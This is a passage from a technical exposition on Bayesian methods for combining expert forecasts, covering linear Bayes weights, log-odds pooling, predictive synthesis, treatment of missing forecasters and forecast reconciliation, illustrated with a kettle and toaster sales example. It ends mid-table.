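The planner's means, variances and covariances are all correct, and both consultants are calibrated, but the premise that the conditional probability is a linear function of the reports is false. The first report of 0.9 should raise the probability by 0.4 and the second by only 0.088, but a linear rule has to add 0.286 each time. It therefore raises the probability too little when only one consultant has information and too much when both report 0.9.

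The linear answer is still fairly good when judged by squared error. Its expected squared error is 0.107, compared with 0.099 for the full Bayesian answer and 0.25 for the prior alone. It is much worse as a probability, because 32 per cent of the time it falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Astfalck and colleagues move negative counts to the nearest permitted value. Doing the same with 1.07 would give a probability of 1, making the planner certain of an event that fails to happen once in every 82 such cases. A planner who bets or buys insurance on that basis could lose a lot of money.

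The limits in Genest and Schervish's theorem would have prevented this, because they rule out two weights of 0.714, which sum to more than 1. The largest equal weights the theorem allows here are 0.5, and with those, two reports of 0.9 give only 0.9. The theorem's rule has to work even if the second report is a copy of the first. This planner knows that it isn't a copy, so using the rule would waste most of the second consultant's information.

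### Adding log odds

The full Bayesian calculation becomes linear on the log-odds scale. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by one factor for each consultant. A consultant whose report the planner would adopt has already multiplied the same prior odds by their own factor. Multiplying the two consultants' odds together therefore counts the prior odds twice, and the planner has to divide by them once. Writing $L(x)$ for the log odds of a probability $x$,

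$$L(p^*) = L(q_1) + L(q_2) - L(p).$$

Here $L(0.9) = 2.197$ and $L(0.5) = 0$, so the revised log odds are 4.394, a probability of 0.988. The revised probability stays between 0 and 1 however many consultants agree. Genest and Schervish also derive a product formula for experts who are conditionally independent.

If the consultants used some of the same evidence, the planner needs to give each report less weight. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, model each expert's evidence as normally distributed, with one mean if the event will happen and another if it won't. For two equally informative experts, the weight on each expert's log odds is $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the correlation between their evidence once the outcome is known. The weight on the prior's log odds is 1 minus the sum of the experts' weights. With $c = 0.5$, each expert's weight is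 0.667, and two reports of 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.949. As $c$ approaches 1, the combined probability approaches 0.9, because the second consultant adds nothing.

These weights also come from covariances, as in linear Bayes estimation. The planner multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix of the experts' evidence by the difference between the two means. But the model requires more than means and covariances, because the log odds are exactly linear only if the evidence is normal, or has some other suitable distribution, under both outcomes.

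The right scale for combining experts' probabilities depends on the event, and isn't always log odds. Lichtendahl and colleagues assume that each expert sees a separate sample of data, and show how to infer the evidence behind each report. The decision maker then adds up the evidence and converts the total into a probability. For the event that a machine won't break down next year, where breakdowns follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate, the rule is linear in the logarithm of each probability. For an event such as a normally distributed profit being above zero, the rule uses the inverse normal distribution function. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted a flexible version of this second rule to predictions of loan defaults and faulty used cars, and it was more accurate than existing methods.

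Their models also show that agreement doesn't always justify a more extreme answer. If the experts share information that the decision maker lacks, the best answer can be closer to the base rate than the average report is. Extremity here means distance from the base rate, not from 0.5. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days, a 40 per cent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 per cent one.

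### Experts who report revised expectations

Experts can use linear Bayes estimation themselves and send the planner their revised expectations. *Bayes linear sufficiency and systems of expert posterior assessments* (Goldstein and O'Hagan, 1996) addresses whether these reports can replace the experts' data. A set of reports is Bayes linear sufficient for the data if also seeing the data would not change the planner's revised expectation of the outcomes. This holds when the error left after using the reports is uncorrelated with the data.

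Suppose one expert has data $D$, shares the planner's prior means and covariances, and reports $g = E_D(r)$ for every outcome. The expert's error, $r - g$, is uncorrelated with $D$ and therefore with $g$, which is a linear function of $D$, so $\text{Cov}(r,g) = \text{Var}(g)$. The report is a calibrated forecast that the planner should adopt unchanged, and it is sufficient for the data.

A report about only some of the outcomes may not be sufficient for the others. In the earlier example, a forecast of 110 kettles and another of 76 toasters led to revised means of 107.34 and 78.97. Imagine that an expert receives both forecasts and tells the planner only the first revised mean. The planner correctly expects 107.34 kettles. But the planner's best estimate for toasters is now

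$$80 + \frac{36.7}{80.7}\times 7.34 = 83.3,$$

where 36.7 is the covariance between toaster sales and the expert's kettle report, and 80.7 is the variance of that report. The planner raises the toaster estimate although the expert has seen evidence that lowers it. The variance for toasters is 47.3 instead of the expert's 21.1. To pass on everything the data say about both products, the expert has to report both means.

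Reports from several experts can also lose information even if each report is sufficient for its own expert's data. For example, the consultants described earlier had one shared and two private signals. Their reports left a variance of 1/3, although the three signals together determine sales exactly.

No information is lost if each expert's data consist of the outcomes, or linear combinations of them, plus noise that is uncorrelated with the outcomes and with the other experts' noise. Let $V$ be the prior variance, and let expert $i$ report a revised mean $m_i$ with revised variance $V_i$ for all the outcomes. By the precision form of the formulas, the combined variance $V_*$ and mean $m_*$ for $k$ experts satisfy

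$$V_*^{-1} = \sum_{i=1}^k V_i^{-1} - (k-1)V^{-1}, \qquad V_*^{-1}m_* = \sum_{i=1}^k V_i^{-1}m_i - (k-1)V^{-1}E(r).$$

Two experts might measure kettle sales as 110 and 105, each with a noise variance of 25, and report revised means of 108 and 104, each with a variance of 20. Both experts have already included the prior, so the planner subtracts the extra copy, as with log odds. The combined precision is 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/100 = 0.09, so the variance is 11.1, and the combined mean is 106.7. The planner would get the same answer from the original measurements.

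### Deferring to more than one expert

Dawid and colleagues define an expert as someone whose probability the planner would adopt if it were the only opinion the planner heard. Adopting it is reasonable if the expert started with the planner's beliefs and has since learned more. Two such experts can still disagree because they have learned different things. Dawid and colleagues compare them to two tables used by an insurance broker. One shows that 11 per cent of 42-year-olds have a motor accident each year, and the other that 18 per cent of travelling salesmen do. The broker would use either figure if it were the only one available, but needs a probability for a 42-year-old travelling salesman.

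Many people would take a weighted average of the consultants' probabilities. One philosophical objection is that averaging conflicts with conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule that a person's new probability should be their old probability conditional on what they have learned. Suppose one consultant has seen the retail chain's letter refusing the kettle and reports 0, while the other reports 0.6. The planner defers to both, so after hearing a report of 0, the planner's own probability should be 0. But any average that gives the second consultant positive weight is above 0.

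The conflict doesn't depend on certainty. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the positive weights on the experts and $\alpha_0$ the weight on the prior, with $\alpha_0 \ge 0$ and a total of 1. Let $d_i = q_i - p$ be the distance of each report from the prior. After hearing only the first expert, the planner has moved by $d_1$, and the expected final move must also be $d_1$:

$$\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 E(d_2|d_1) = d_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E(d_2|d_1) = \frac{1-\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\,d_1.$$

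The weights add up to 1, so the slope for predicting the second report from the first is at least 1. By the same argument, so is the slope for predicting the first from the second. But the product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between the reports, which can't be more than 1. Both slopes must therefore equal 1, so averaging is compatible with deference to both experts only if they always give the same report.

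The proof requires that the prior's weight not be negative, but linear Bayes estimation does not. If two equally good experts have reports with correlation $b$, their linear Bayes weights are $1/(1+b)$ each, and the prior's weight is $-(1-b)/(1+b)$, which is negative unless the reports are identical. Dawid and colleagues prove that a linear rule for two such experts can't give positive weight to both experts and the prior. They also give an example, due to Mark Schervish, in which a linear rule with a negative prior weight is exactly the conditional probability.

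Their example fits the planner's earlier survey of shops. The share of shops that would stock the kettle has a beta prior with both parameters equal to 2, and the event is that one particular shop will stock it. Two researchers each ring four different shops and report their revised probability for that shop. The correct rule is

$$p^* = \tfrac{2}{3}q_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}q_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5).$$

If each researcher hears three yeses, each reports 5/8 = 0.625. The rule gives 0.667, the same as pooling all eight calls into one survey, (2 + 6)/12. If all eight shops say yes, each researcher reports only 0.75, and the rule gives 0.833. In this example, the planner defers to each researcher, the researchers often disagree, and the linear rule always agrees with conditionalisation.

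The objection therefore rules out averaging but not weights calculated from covariances, which are consistent with deference even when the linear rule isn't exact. In the example with two reports of 0.9, a planner who has heard only the first expects the second to be 0.66 on average. The planner's final answer, averaged over the second report, is 0.5 + 0.714 × (0.4 + 0.16) = 0.9. So the linear rule is right on average after each possible first report, even though some of its final answers are impossible.

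The refusal letter example is still a problem for a covariance-based rule. If one expert can be certain while the other's report varies, a rule with fixed weights can return 0 every time the first expert reports 0 only if it always ignores the second expert. Log odds handle this case because a report of 0 has log odds of minus infinity, which outweighs any finite log odds from the other expert.

The objection also applies to Genest and Schervish's rule if the planner defers to every expert. The expected reports then equal the prior. The limits on $\lambda$ rule out a negative weight on the prior, and they also rule out weights above 1, which a negative weight on one expert would require. Under the rule, the planner can therefore only adopt one expert's report and ignore the other's, unless the two always agree. But a planner who defers to both experts has specified much more than their expected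 reports, and no longer needs a rule that works for every distribution with those means.

Even deferring to each expert doesn't determine how to combine their reports. Dawid and colleagues show that whenever two experts' reports have a continuous joint distribution compatible with deference to both, some coherent rule would turn every pair of reports into a probability of 0 or 1. The broker could know how accident rates by age and by occupation vary together across the population and still not know the rate for 42-year-old travelling salesmen. The linear Bayes estimate is the same under all these rules because calibration fixes each report's covariance with the event. To get the exact probability, the broker needs either accident records for people in both groups or an assumption about how age and occupation interact, such as conditional independence.

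## Bayesian predictive synthesis and its linear case

Many forecasters report a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. Central banks, for example, survey economists about how likely inflation is to fall in each of several ranges. A consultant who expects sales of 110 kettles, give or take 5, is more certain than one who expects 110, give or take 15, but the two reports have the same effect if the planner puts only the 110 into the linear formulas. Adding the reported standard deviation to $g$ as another forecast doesn't solve the problem, because the revised variance never depends on the numbers received.

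Bayesian predictive synthesis uses each consultant's whole forecast density without requiring the enormous joint distribution that a full Bayesian update would need. The planner only has to specify what they would believe about sales if each consultant were certain of a single value.

### The synthesis formula

Suppose a consultant gives probabilities that next month's market will be weak, normal or strong, and the planner wants the probability of running out of kettles. The planner judges that this probability would be 0.05 if the consultant were certain of a weak market, 0.20 for a normal one and 0.70 for a strong one. The consultant reports probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The planner weights the three judgements by these probabilities and adds them, which gives 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.32.

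The synthesis formula extends this calculation to densities and to several forecasters. If forecaster $j$ reports the density $h_j$, and $H$ stands for all $J$ reports, the planner's revised density for the outcome is

$$p(r|H) = \int \alpha(r|x)\,\prod_{j=1}^{J} h_j(x_j)\,dx.$$

Here $x = (x_1,\dots,x_J)$ contains one latent value for each forecaster. The synthesis function, $\alpha(r|x)$, is the density the planner would have for the outcome $r$ if each forecaster $j$ were certain of the value $x_j$. (Most papers on synthesis write the outcome as $y$.) To simulate from the formula, the planner independently draws a latent value from each reported density, then draws an outcome from $\alpha(r|x)$.

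Although the values are drawn independently, the planner can still believe that the forecasters are related. If two of them usually repeat each other, the planner can account for this by choosing a synthesis function that gives each of them less weight.

Before the reports arrive, the planner also has an expectation of their product, $m(x) = E[\prod_j h_j(x_j)]$, averaged over all the densities that the forecasters might report. It serves as the planner's prior for the latent values, and it has to satisfy the consistency condition

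$$p(r) = \int \alpha(r|x)\,m(x)\,dx.$$

For instance, if the planner expected the consultant to report 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three markets, the prior probability of running out must be 0.015 + 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.255. A planner who had put it at 0.4 would have to change that figure, the expected report or the three conditional answers. Johnson and West (2018) point out in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* that the planner's beliefs about the outcome don't change when the reported densities multiply to exactly $m(x)$. They describe replacing $m$ with the reported densities, while keeping $\alpha$ unchanged, as an application of Jeffrey's rule.

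### Where the formula comes from

The formula developed from Genest and Schervish's linear rule for the probability of a single event. West and Crosse (1992) extended that rule to a forecaster who divides a quantity's range into many bands and gives a probability for each. As the bands narrow, the sum over them becomes the integral above for one forecaster. Mike West's *Modelling agent forecast distributions* (1992) also dealt with a single forecaster, including one who reports only part of a distribution, such as a few quantiles.

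McAlinn and West (2017) gave the formula for several forecasters in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* and cited the 1992 work as its origin. Masuda and Irie could not find a proof in the earlier papers for the case of several forecasters who each report on many bands, so they gave two proofs.

If the planner has specified $m$, a short argument gives the formula. Let $f_{j,i}$ be forecaster $j$'s probability for band $i$. Let $\Pi_{i_1\dots i_J}$ be the planner's probability of some event, such as sales below 90, if forecaster 1 were certain of band $i_1$, forecaster 2 of band $i_2$, and so on. Suppose there is a small chance $\varepsilon$ that the forecasters will send one particular set of reports. Replace that set with all the sets in which every forecaster is certain of one band, and give each combination of bands a chance of $\varepsilon f_{1,i_1}\cdots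 f_{J,i_J}$. The expected product of the reports stays the same, so $m$ doesn't change.

The planner's probability today must equal the average of their later probabilities in both cases, so the two sets of possibilities must contribute the same amount to that average. The revised probability after the original reports is therefore

$$p^* = \sum_{i_1}\cdots\sum_{i_J}\Pi_{i_1\dots i_J}\;f_{1,i_1}\cdots f_{J,i_J},$$

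which becomes the integral as the bands narrow. The argument requires the rule to work for every distribution of reports with the stated $m$, and it requires $m$ to give every combination of bands some probability.

Masuda and Irie use less information. They start from Genest and Schervish's condition that one rule must work for every distribution with the stated expected reports. One of their proofs adds the forecasters one at a time. The other uses the fact that a rule valid for every kind of dependence between reports must also be valid for independent reports.

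That condition rules out most of the synthesis functions that people use. If every forecaster is certain, the rule reduces to a constant plus a separate term for each forecaster, so $\alpha(r|x)$ has to be a sum of such terms. A weighted average of the reported densities has this form, but a normal regression of the outcome on several latent values doesn't. A planner who wants to use a regression therefore has to specify the expected product $m$, because the separate expected reports are not enough.

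Neither route determines the synthesis function. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) leaves the function's design to the analyst, as do most papers in this field. Two planners can receive the same densities, satisfy the consistency condition and still reach very different conclusions. Both methods are coherent under the theory, so the only way to tell which planner forecasts better is to compare their past forecasts with outcomes.

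### The linear case

Suppose the synthesis function has mean $a + Bx$ and a constant variance matrix $V$. Let the reported densities have means $f$, and let $S$ be the diagonal matrix of their variances. Averaging over the latent values gives

$$E(r|H) = a + Bf, \qquad \text{Var}(r|H) = V + B\,S\,B^\top.$$

$V$ is the uncertainty that would remain if every forecaster were certain, and $BSB^\top$ is the part that comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty. Neither formula requires a normal distribution. McAlinn and West give the same result for one outcome, although their printed formula for the mean has the latent value $x_j$ where the forecaster's reported mean should be.

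Now let the forecasters send point forecasts, so that $S = 0$ and $f = g$, and choose

$$B = \text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}, \qquad a = E(r) - B\,E(g), \qquad V = \text{Var}_g(r).$$

The revised mean becomes $E(r) + B(g - E(g))$ and the revised variance becomes $\text{Var}_g(r)$, which are the linear Bayes formulas. In the original kettle example, $a$ is 20, $B$ is 0.8 and $V$ is 20.

The consistency condition shows what happens when the reports have some spread. Before they arrive, the latent values have variance $\text{Var}_m(x)$, so the prior variance of the outcome must be $V + B\,\text{Var}_m(x)\,B^\top$. Using this to replace $V$ gives

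$$\text{Var}(r|H) = \text{Var}(r) - B\,\bigl(\text{Var}_m(x) - S\bigr)\,B^\top.$$

$\text{Var}_m(x)$ is the sum of the variance of the reported means, $\text{Var}(f)$, and the average reported variance, $E(S)$. Suppose the planner thinks the consultant's reported means have a variance of 100 and the reported variances average 25. Then $\text{Var}_m(x)$ is 125, and with $B = 0.8$ and $V = 20$ the prior variance of sales is 100, as before. The table shows what happens when the consultant reports a mean of 110 with different standard deviations.

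| Reported standard deviation | Revised mean | Revised variance from synthesis | Revised variance from linear Bayes, using only the reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 22.6 | 36 |
| 5 | 108 | 36 | 36 |
| 12 | 108 | 112.2 | 36 |

The vaguest report leaves the planner less certain than before. With one forecaster, this happens whenever the reported variance exceeds $\text{Var}_m(x)$, which here means a standard deviation above 11.2. Linear Bayes estimation can't produce this result, because its variance of 36 is the average of the synthesis variances over all the reports the planner might receive.

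Whether the planner should become less certain depends on why the report is vague. If the consultant has noticed that the market has become volatile, a variance of 112.2 may be right. If the consultant knows very little, the planner has no reason to give up their own knowledge or to keep moving the mean by 0.8 units for each unit of surprise. A planner who treated the reported variance of 144 as measurement noise would use a weight of 0.41, which gives a revised mean of 104.1 and a variance of 59. Regression synthesis can't reduce the weight in this way, because the planner's response to a vague report is always an average of their responses to reports given with certainty.

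Because $S$ is diagonal, the revised variance can rise too little when many forecasters notice the same thing. In the earlier example of ten kettle consultants whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, each consultant's weight was about 0.088. If all ten raise their reported variance from 25 to 100 because the market has become volatile, the revised variance rises by only 10 × 0.088² × 75, or 5.8, because the formula draws the latent values independently and most of the extra spread averages out. A larger $V$ would have to represent the shared volatility, which is one reason for letting $V$ change over time.

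### Weights that change over time

McAlinn and West turn the linear case into a model for a series of forecasts. In period $t$,

$$r_t = \theta_{0,t} + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j,t}\,x_{j,t} + \nu_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t,$$

where $\nu_t$ and $\omega_t$ are random noise. The intercept $\theta_{0,t}$ and the weights $\theta_{j,t}$ drift from one period to the next, and so does the variance of $\nu_t$. The analyst controls the speed of the drift with discount factors. A factor of 0.95 increases the variance of the weights by about 5 per cent each period before the next outcome arrives, so old data gradually lose influence.

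The model estimates bias and overlap from the record, so the planner doesn't have to state them in advance. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one. McAlinn and West defend this freedom by pointing out that when every forecast is too high, no weighted average of them can correct the error, whereas a changing intercept can.

A simulation estimates all the unknowns by alternating between two steps. The first treats the latent values as known and draws the weights with a Kalman filter followed by a backward pass. The second treats the weights as known and draws the latent values. When the reports are normal distributions, this second step is a linear Bayes revision, with the reported means and variances as the prior and the actual outcome as the observation. Repeating both steps thousands of times gives a sample from the distribution of all the unknowns.

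This is much more work than inverting one matrix. With four forecasters and 151 quarters, the analyst must estimate four latent values, five coefficients and a variance for each quarter, or about 1,500 unknowns. The analyst must also rerun the whole simulation whenever a new outcome arrives, and McAlinn and West recommend a separate model for each forecast horizon. They consider the computing minor relative to the improvement in forecasts. The modelling is probably the greater burden for someone like the planner, who would have to choose the starting weights, their variances and two discount factors, and may have only 24 months of data to correct a bad choice.

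### US inflation, 1990 to 2014

McAlinn and West tested the method on quarterly US inflation. Their four forecasters were simple regression models with changing coefficients. Two used only past inflation, one with a single lag and the other with three, and the other two also used past interest rates and unemployment. The models were trained on data beginning in 1961, and the combination methods were trained on forecasts beginning in 1977. The comparison covered the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014.

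The table gives mean squared forecast errors. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, and DeCo is an existing method for combining densities with changing weights.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.4156 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.0617 | 0.4882 |
| Equal-weight average of densities | 0.0575 | 0.4275 |
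| DeCo | 0.0571 | 0.4156 |
| Synthesis fitted to one-quarter forecasts | 0.0512 | 0.4001 |
| Synthesis fitted to four-quarter forecasts | | 0.3686 |

Synthesis had 11 per cent less error than the equal-weight average at one quarter ahead and 14 per cent less at four quarters ahead. Model averaging did badly because by 1990 it had put almost all its weight on the model with three lags of inflation. Synthesis sharply reduced that model's weight during the subprime mortgage crisis.

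The choice of horizon greatly affected the density forecasts. When McAlinn and West extended the one-quarter synthesis model to four quarters, its densities were far too narrow, and the equal-weight average gave the actual outcome about 2.4 times as much probability density in a typical quarter. When they fitted synthesis directly to four-quarter forecasts, it gave about 2.2 times as much density as the equal-weight average. One quarter ahead, synthesis gave only about 9 per cent more density than the average.

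These results are encouraging, but they come from one series and four similar models. The data were the revised figures available in 2015, which nobody had at the time of the forecasts. McAlinn and West also chose the priors and discount factors partly for their forecasting performance, though they report that nearby values lead to the same conclusions. The point forecasts come from a linear rule with changing weights, so a Kalman filter applied directly to the models' point forecasts might have achieved much of the improvement, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

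### Forecasters who miss a round

Panels of forecasters are rarely complete. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and many skip rounds or are absent for years. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) treat a missing report as a latent value, predict it from the reports received, and carry the uncertainty of that prediction into the result.

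In the kettle example, two consultants whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 each get a weight of 0.421, and together they leave a variance of 15.8. Their forecasts have a correlation of 0.9. If one consultant doesn't report, the planner should expect the missing forecast to differ from its mean by 0.9 times as much as the other forecast differs from its own. The remaining consultant's weight becomes 0.421 + 0.9 × 0.421 = 0.8 and the variance rises to 20, the same as for a planner who has only one consultant. The common practice of dropping the missing forecast and scaling up the other weight to the same total would give a weight of 0.842, and would not by itself increase the variance.

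Johnson and colleagues derive the same transfer of weight for any number of missing forecasters. But their printed intercept uses the reported means where it should use the prior means, which would cancel the transfer in the quarter when a forecaster drops out.

They tested the method on forecasts of euro-area inflation a year ahead from the 16 forecasters with the most reports, none of whom took part in every quarter. They used the first 42 quarters to set the starting values and the remaining 57 for the test. With a latent correlation of 0.99 between forecasters, synthesis had a root-mean-square error 7 to 8 per cent lower than a simple average of the available forecasts. In a typical quarter, it also gave the actual outcome about 1.8 times as much density as the simple average did. Filling each gap with the forecaster's last report made the simple average 3 per cent less accurate.

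The improvement in point forecasts depends on the assumed correlation. When Johnson and colleagues set it to zero, which prevents a missing forecaster's weight from passing to the others, the point forecasts had an error 13 to 16 per cent higher than the simple average's. The density forecasts kept almost all of their large advantage over the simple average.

Most of the gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. In the middle of the test period, synthesis sometimes did worse than the simple average. During the surge, the model moved weight from the forecasters to the intercept. Some of the gain may therefore come from the intercept, which can follow rising inflation and which the simple average lacks, rather than from the treatment of missing reports. Ordinary synthesis requires a complete panel, so Johnson and colleagues couldn't test it to separate the two effects.

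### Weights that depend on the outcome

One consultant might forecast ordinary months well while another is better at booms. No single pair of weights can express this, but a mixture can:

$$\alpha(r|x) = w_0(x)\,h_0(r) + \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j(x)\,\delta_{x_j}(r).$$

Here $\delta_{x_j}$ puts all its probability on the value $x_j$, and $h_0$ is a baseline density that the planner supplies in case all the forecasters are wrong. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. If they are constant, the formula gives a weighted average of the reported densities and the baseline. If $w_j$ depends only on $x_j$, forecaster $j$ contributes $w_j(r)h_j(r)$ to the revised density, so the weight varies with the outcome.

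In a mixture, the revised variance depends on how much the forecasts disagree. With equal constant weights on two point forecasts of 105 and 115, and none on the baseline, the revised mean is 110 and the variance is 25. If both forecasts are 110, the variance is zero. In the linear case, $V$ is the same for both pairs of forecasts.

Johnson and West choose weights that fall when a forecast is either too surprising or too predictable given the others. In their application, a forecast exactly equal to the value expected from the others gets half its usual weight, because it adds little information. A forecast five standard deviations from that value also gets about half. They tested the method on daily euro–dollar exchange rates over the last 100 trading days of 2016. Model averaging had a root-mean-square error 1.4 per cent lower than their method's, the equal-weight average had one 0.2 per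 cent lower, and one individual model beat all three combinations.

Later work by the same authors gives each forecaster a bell-shaped weight,

$$w_j(x_j) = q_j\exp\left[-\frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right],$$

where the maximum weights $q_j$ add up to one. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, show that these weights can become almost constant when an analyst estimates them from data. The reason is that forecaster $j$'s weight can never exceed $q_j$, and making the bell narrower gives the lost weight to the baseline instead of to another forecaster.

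An example with two forecasters illustrates this. One is right about the shape of the distribution below zero, and the other is right above zero. The ideal weights would shift entirely from the first forecaster to the second at zero. With a very wide baseline, the best-fitting bell curves are so broad that one weight is constant and the other nearly constant. When the baseline instead has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, the baseline receives 58 per cent of the total weight.

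Matano and Irie propose softmax weights instead. Each forecaster gets a score $\eta_j$ that is a linear or quadratic function of $x_j$, and the weight is

$$w_j(x) = \frac{e^{\eta_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{\eta_k}}.$$

When one forecaster's score falls, the baseline and the other forecasters all gain weight, so the weights can switch sharply. Matano and Irie also replace each spike $\delta_{x_j}$ with a normal density and estimate its bias and variance as part of the model.

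In a simulation with 1,000 observations and two biased forecasters, the softmax weights switched near zero as intended, while the bell-shaped weights stayed almost constant. Yet their average log scores (higher is better) were nearly equal at −1.821 and −1.828, compared with −2.069 for a weighted average of the original densities. Almost all the improvement therefore came from correcting the forecasters' bias and spread rather than from switching the weights. In another simulation with ten observations, the plain weighted average had the best score.

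Because the model learns the spread, it can also use forecasts that aren't densities. Matano and Irie use an expert's predictions of revenue for film programmes at two cinemas, the Brattle and the Harvard Square. For each programme, the expert gave the three quartiles and two values described as "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high". Matano and Irie treat these extremes as the 1 and 99 per cent quantiles, and each of the five numbers as a point forecast from a separate forecaster. The model learns how much spread to put around each number and how much weight to give it. They fitted the model to 52 programmes at the Brattle and 42 at the Harvard Square, and tested it on the next 26 and 21.

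The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to the expert's five numbers. The table also gives the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of the whole distribution, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Brattle, log score | Brattle, ranked score | Harvard Square, log score | Harvard Square, ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution fitted to the quantiles | −0.059 | 0.1410 | −0.325 | 0.1669 |
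| Bell-shaped weights | −0.088 | 0.1403 | −0.263 | 0.1708 |
| Linear softmax weights | −0.042 | 0.1378 | −0.216 | 0.1662 |
| Quadratic softmax weights | −0.047 | 0.1376 | −0.213 | 0.1654 |

Both softmax versions beat the fitted normal distribution on every measure, but they reduced the ranked score by less than 3 per cent, and 47 programmes are too few to be confident about differences of that size. The linear version's fitted weights were nearly constant, yet it scored about as well as the quadratic one. For these cinemas, learning how much spread to put around the expert's numbers was useful, but there is little sign that varying the weights with the outcome helped.

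## Revising a whole system from a forecast of one part

Outside forecasts often cover a different quantity from the one the planner needs. The finance department may forecast total sales when the factory needs separate figures for kettles and toasters, or a consultant may forecast kettle sales when the warehouse needs the total. The planner can use one such forecast to revise the estimates for every linked item, just as the kettle forecast earlier raised expected toaster sales, and the revised item figures still sum to the revised total.

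Mike West and Jeff Harrison's textbook on Bayesian forecasting, first published in 1989, gives a two-step method for revising a whole system from a forecast of one part. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping adapted it in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024) to revise forecasts for tens of thousands of retail sales series.

### The two steps

Let $a = c^\top r$ be the quantity that an outside forecaster has predicted. The vector $c$ is all ones if that quantity is a total, and if it is a single item, $c$ has a one in that item's place and zeros elsewhere. Under the planner's prior, $a$ has mean $f$ and variance $q$, and the forecaster reports mean $\hat f$ and variance $\hat q$.

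The first step revises only the forecast quantity:

$$f^* = f + \rho\,(\hat f - f), \qquad q^* = (1-\rho^2)\,q + \rho^2\,\hat q.$$

$\rho$ measures the quality of the forecast. If $\rho$ is 0, the planner ignores the report, and if it is 1, the planner adopts the reported mean and variance. The formulas are the linear case of density synthesis for one forecaster, with a weight of $\rho$. This weight is correct only if the forecaster's values vary as much as the outcome does. The planner may have to rescale the forecast first, because a calibrated forecast should get a weight of 1 and a noisy measurement should get a weight of $\rho^2$.

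The second step passes the change on to the items. Let $k = \text{Cov}(r,a) = \text{Var}(r)\,c$. The planner's prior splits the items into a part that follows $a$ and a leftover $u$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$r = E(r) + \frac{k}{q}\,(a-f) + u.$$

West and Harrison assume that if the planner knew $a$, the forecast would add nothing about the items. The report therefore changes the mean and variance of $a$ but not those of $u$, and the revised mean and variance of the items are

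$$E^*(r) = E(r) + \frac{k}{q}\,(f^*-f), \qquad \text{Var}^*(r) = \text{Var}(r) - \frac{k\,k^\top}{q^2}\,(q - q^*).$$

The planner expects to sell 100 kettles and 80 toasters, with variances of 100 and 64 and a covariance of 40, so the total has a mean of 180 and a variance of 244. Suppose the finance department forecasts a total of 200 with a variance of 61, and the planner adopts both figures. Kettles have a covariance of 140 with the total and toasters 104, so kettles get 140/244, or 57 per cent, of the extra 20 units. The revised means are 111.5 and 88.5. An item's share depends on its covariance with the total rather than its expected sales, so a product whose sales were fixed by contract would get none of the increase because its covariance would be zero. The variances fall to 39.8 and 30.8. The covariance becomes −4.8 because the planner now knows the total fairly well, so higher kettle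 sales than expected would suggest lower toaster sales.

The 2024 paper by Hollyman and colleagues works through a forecast of one item. Items A and B have prior means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. An outside forecast gives A a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9, which the paper adopts in full. The covariances of A and B with the forecast quantity are 1 and 0.5, so

$$E^*(r) = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.05\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Var}^*(r) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix} - 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 0.975\end{pmatrix}.$$

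The mean of the total rises to 0.15 and its variance falls from 3 to 2.775.

The paper's printed variance formula divides by $\hat q^2$, the squared variance of the outside forecast, but it should divide by $q^2$. As printed, the formula would give A a variance of 0.877, although the paper's worked answer is 0.9, which is correct. With a more precise forecast, $\hat q = 0.5$, the printed formula would give A a variance of −1, which is impossible.

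### When the forecast also reveals the mix

The assumption behind the second step fails when a forecaster builds the total from information about particular items. Suppose a consultant measures kettle demand with a noise variance of 25, knows nothing new about toasters, and reports the kettle measurement plus 80 as a forecast of the total. This forecast is 10 units higher than the planner expected. If the planner knows how the consultant made it, the linear Bayes formulas give the same revision as for the original kettle forecast, an increase in expected sales of 8 kettles and 3.2 toasters.

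A planner who sees only a forecast of the total can correctly raise the total by 11.2 units. But the second step then splits the increase into 6.4 kettles and 4.8 toasters, and both figures are wrong because the method leaves out the forecast's information about the mix.

With a record of past forecasts, the planner can test the assumption. For each month, the planner subtracts from kettle sales the amount predicted from the actual total, then plots the leftover against the forecast of the total. If the assumption holds, the plot should show no slope. With this consultant, the leftover would rise by about 0.16 kettles for each extra unit in the forecast. The planner can correct for this by specifying the covariance of the forecast with each item directly, or by asking the consultant for the breakdown.

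### Evidence or adoption

Adopting a forecast is different from treating it as evidence. The table shows four ways to use the forecast that A has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9.

| Treatment of the report | Mean of A | Mean of B | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
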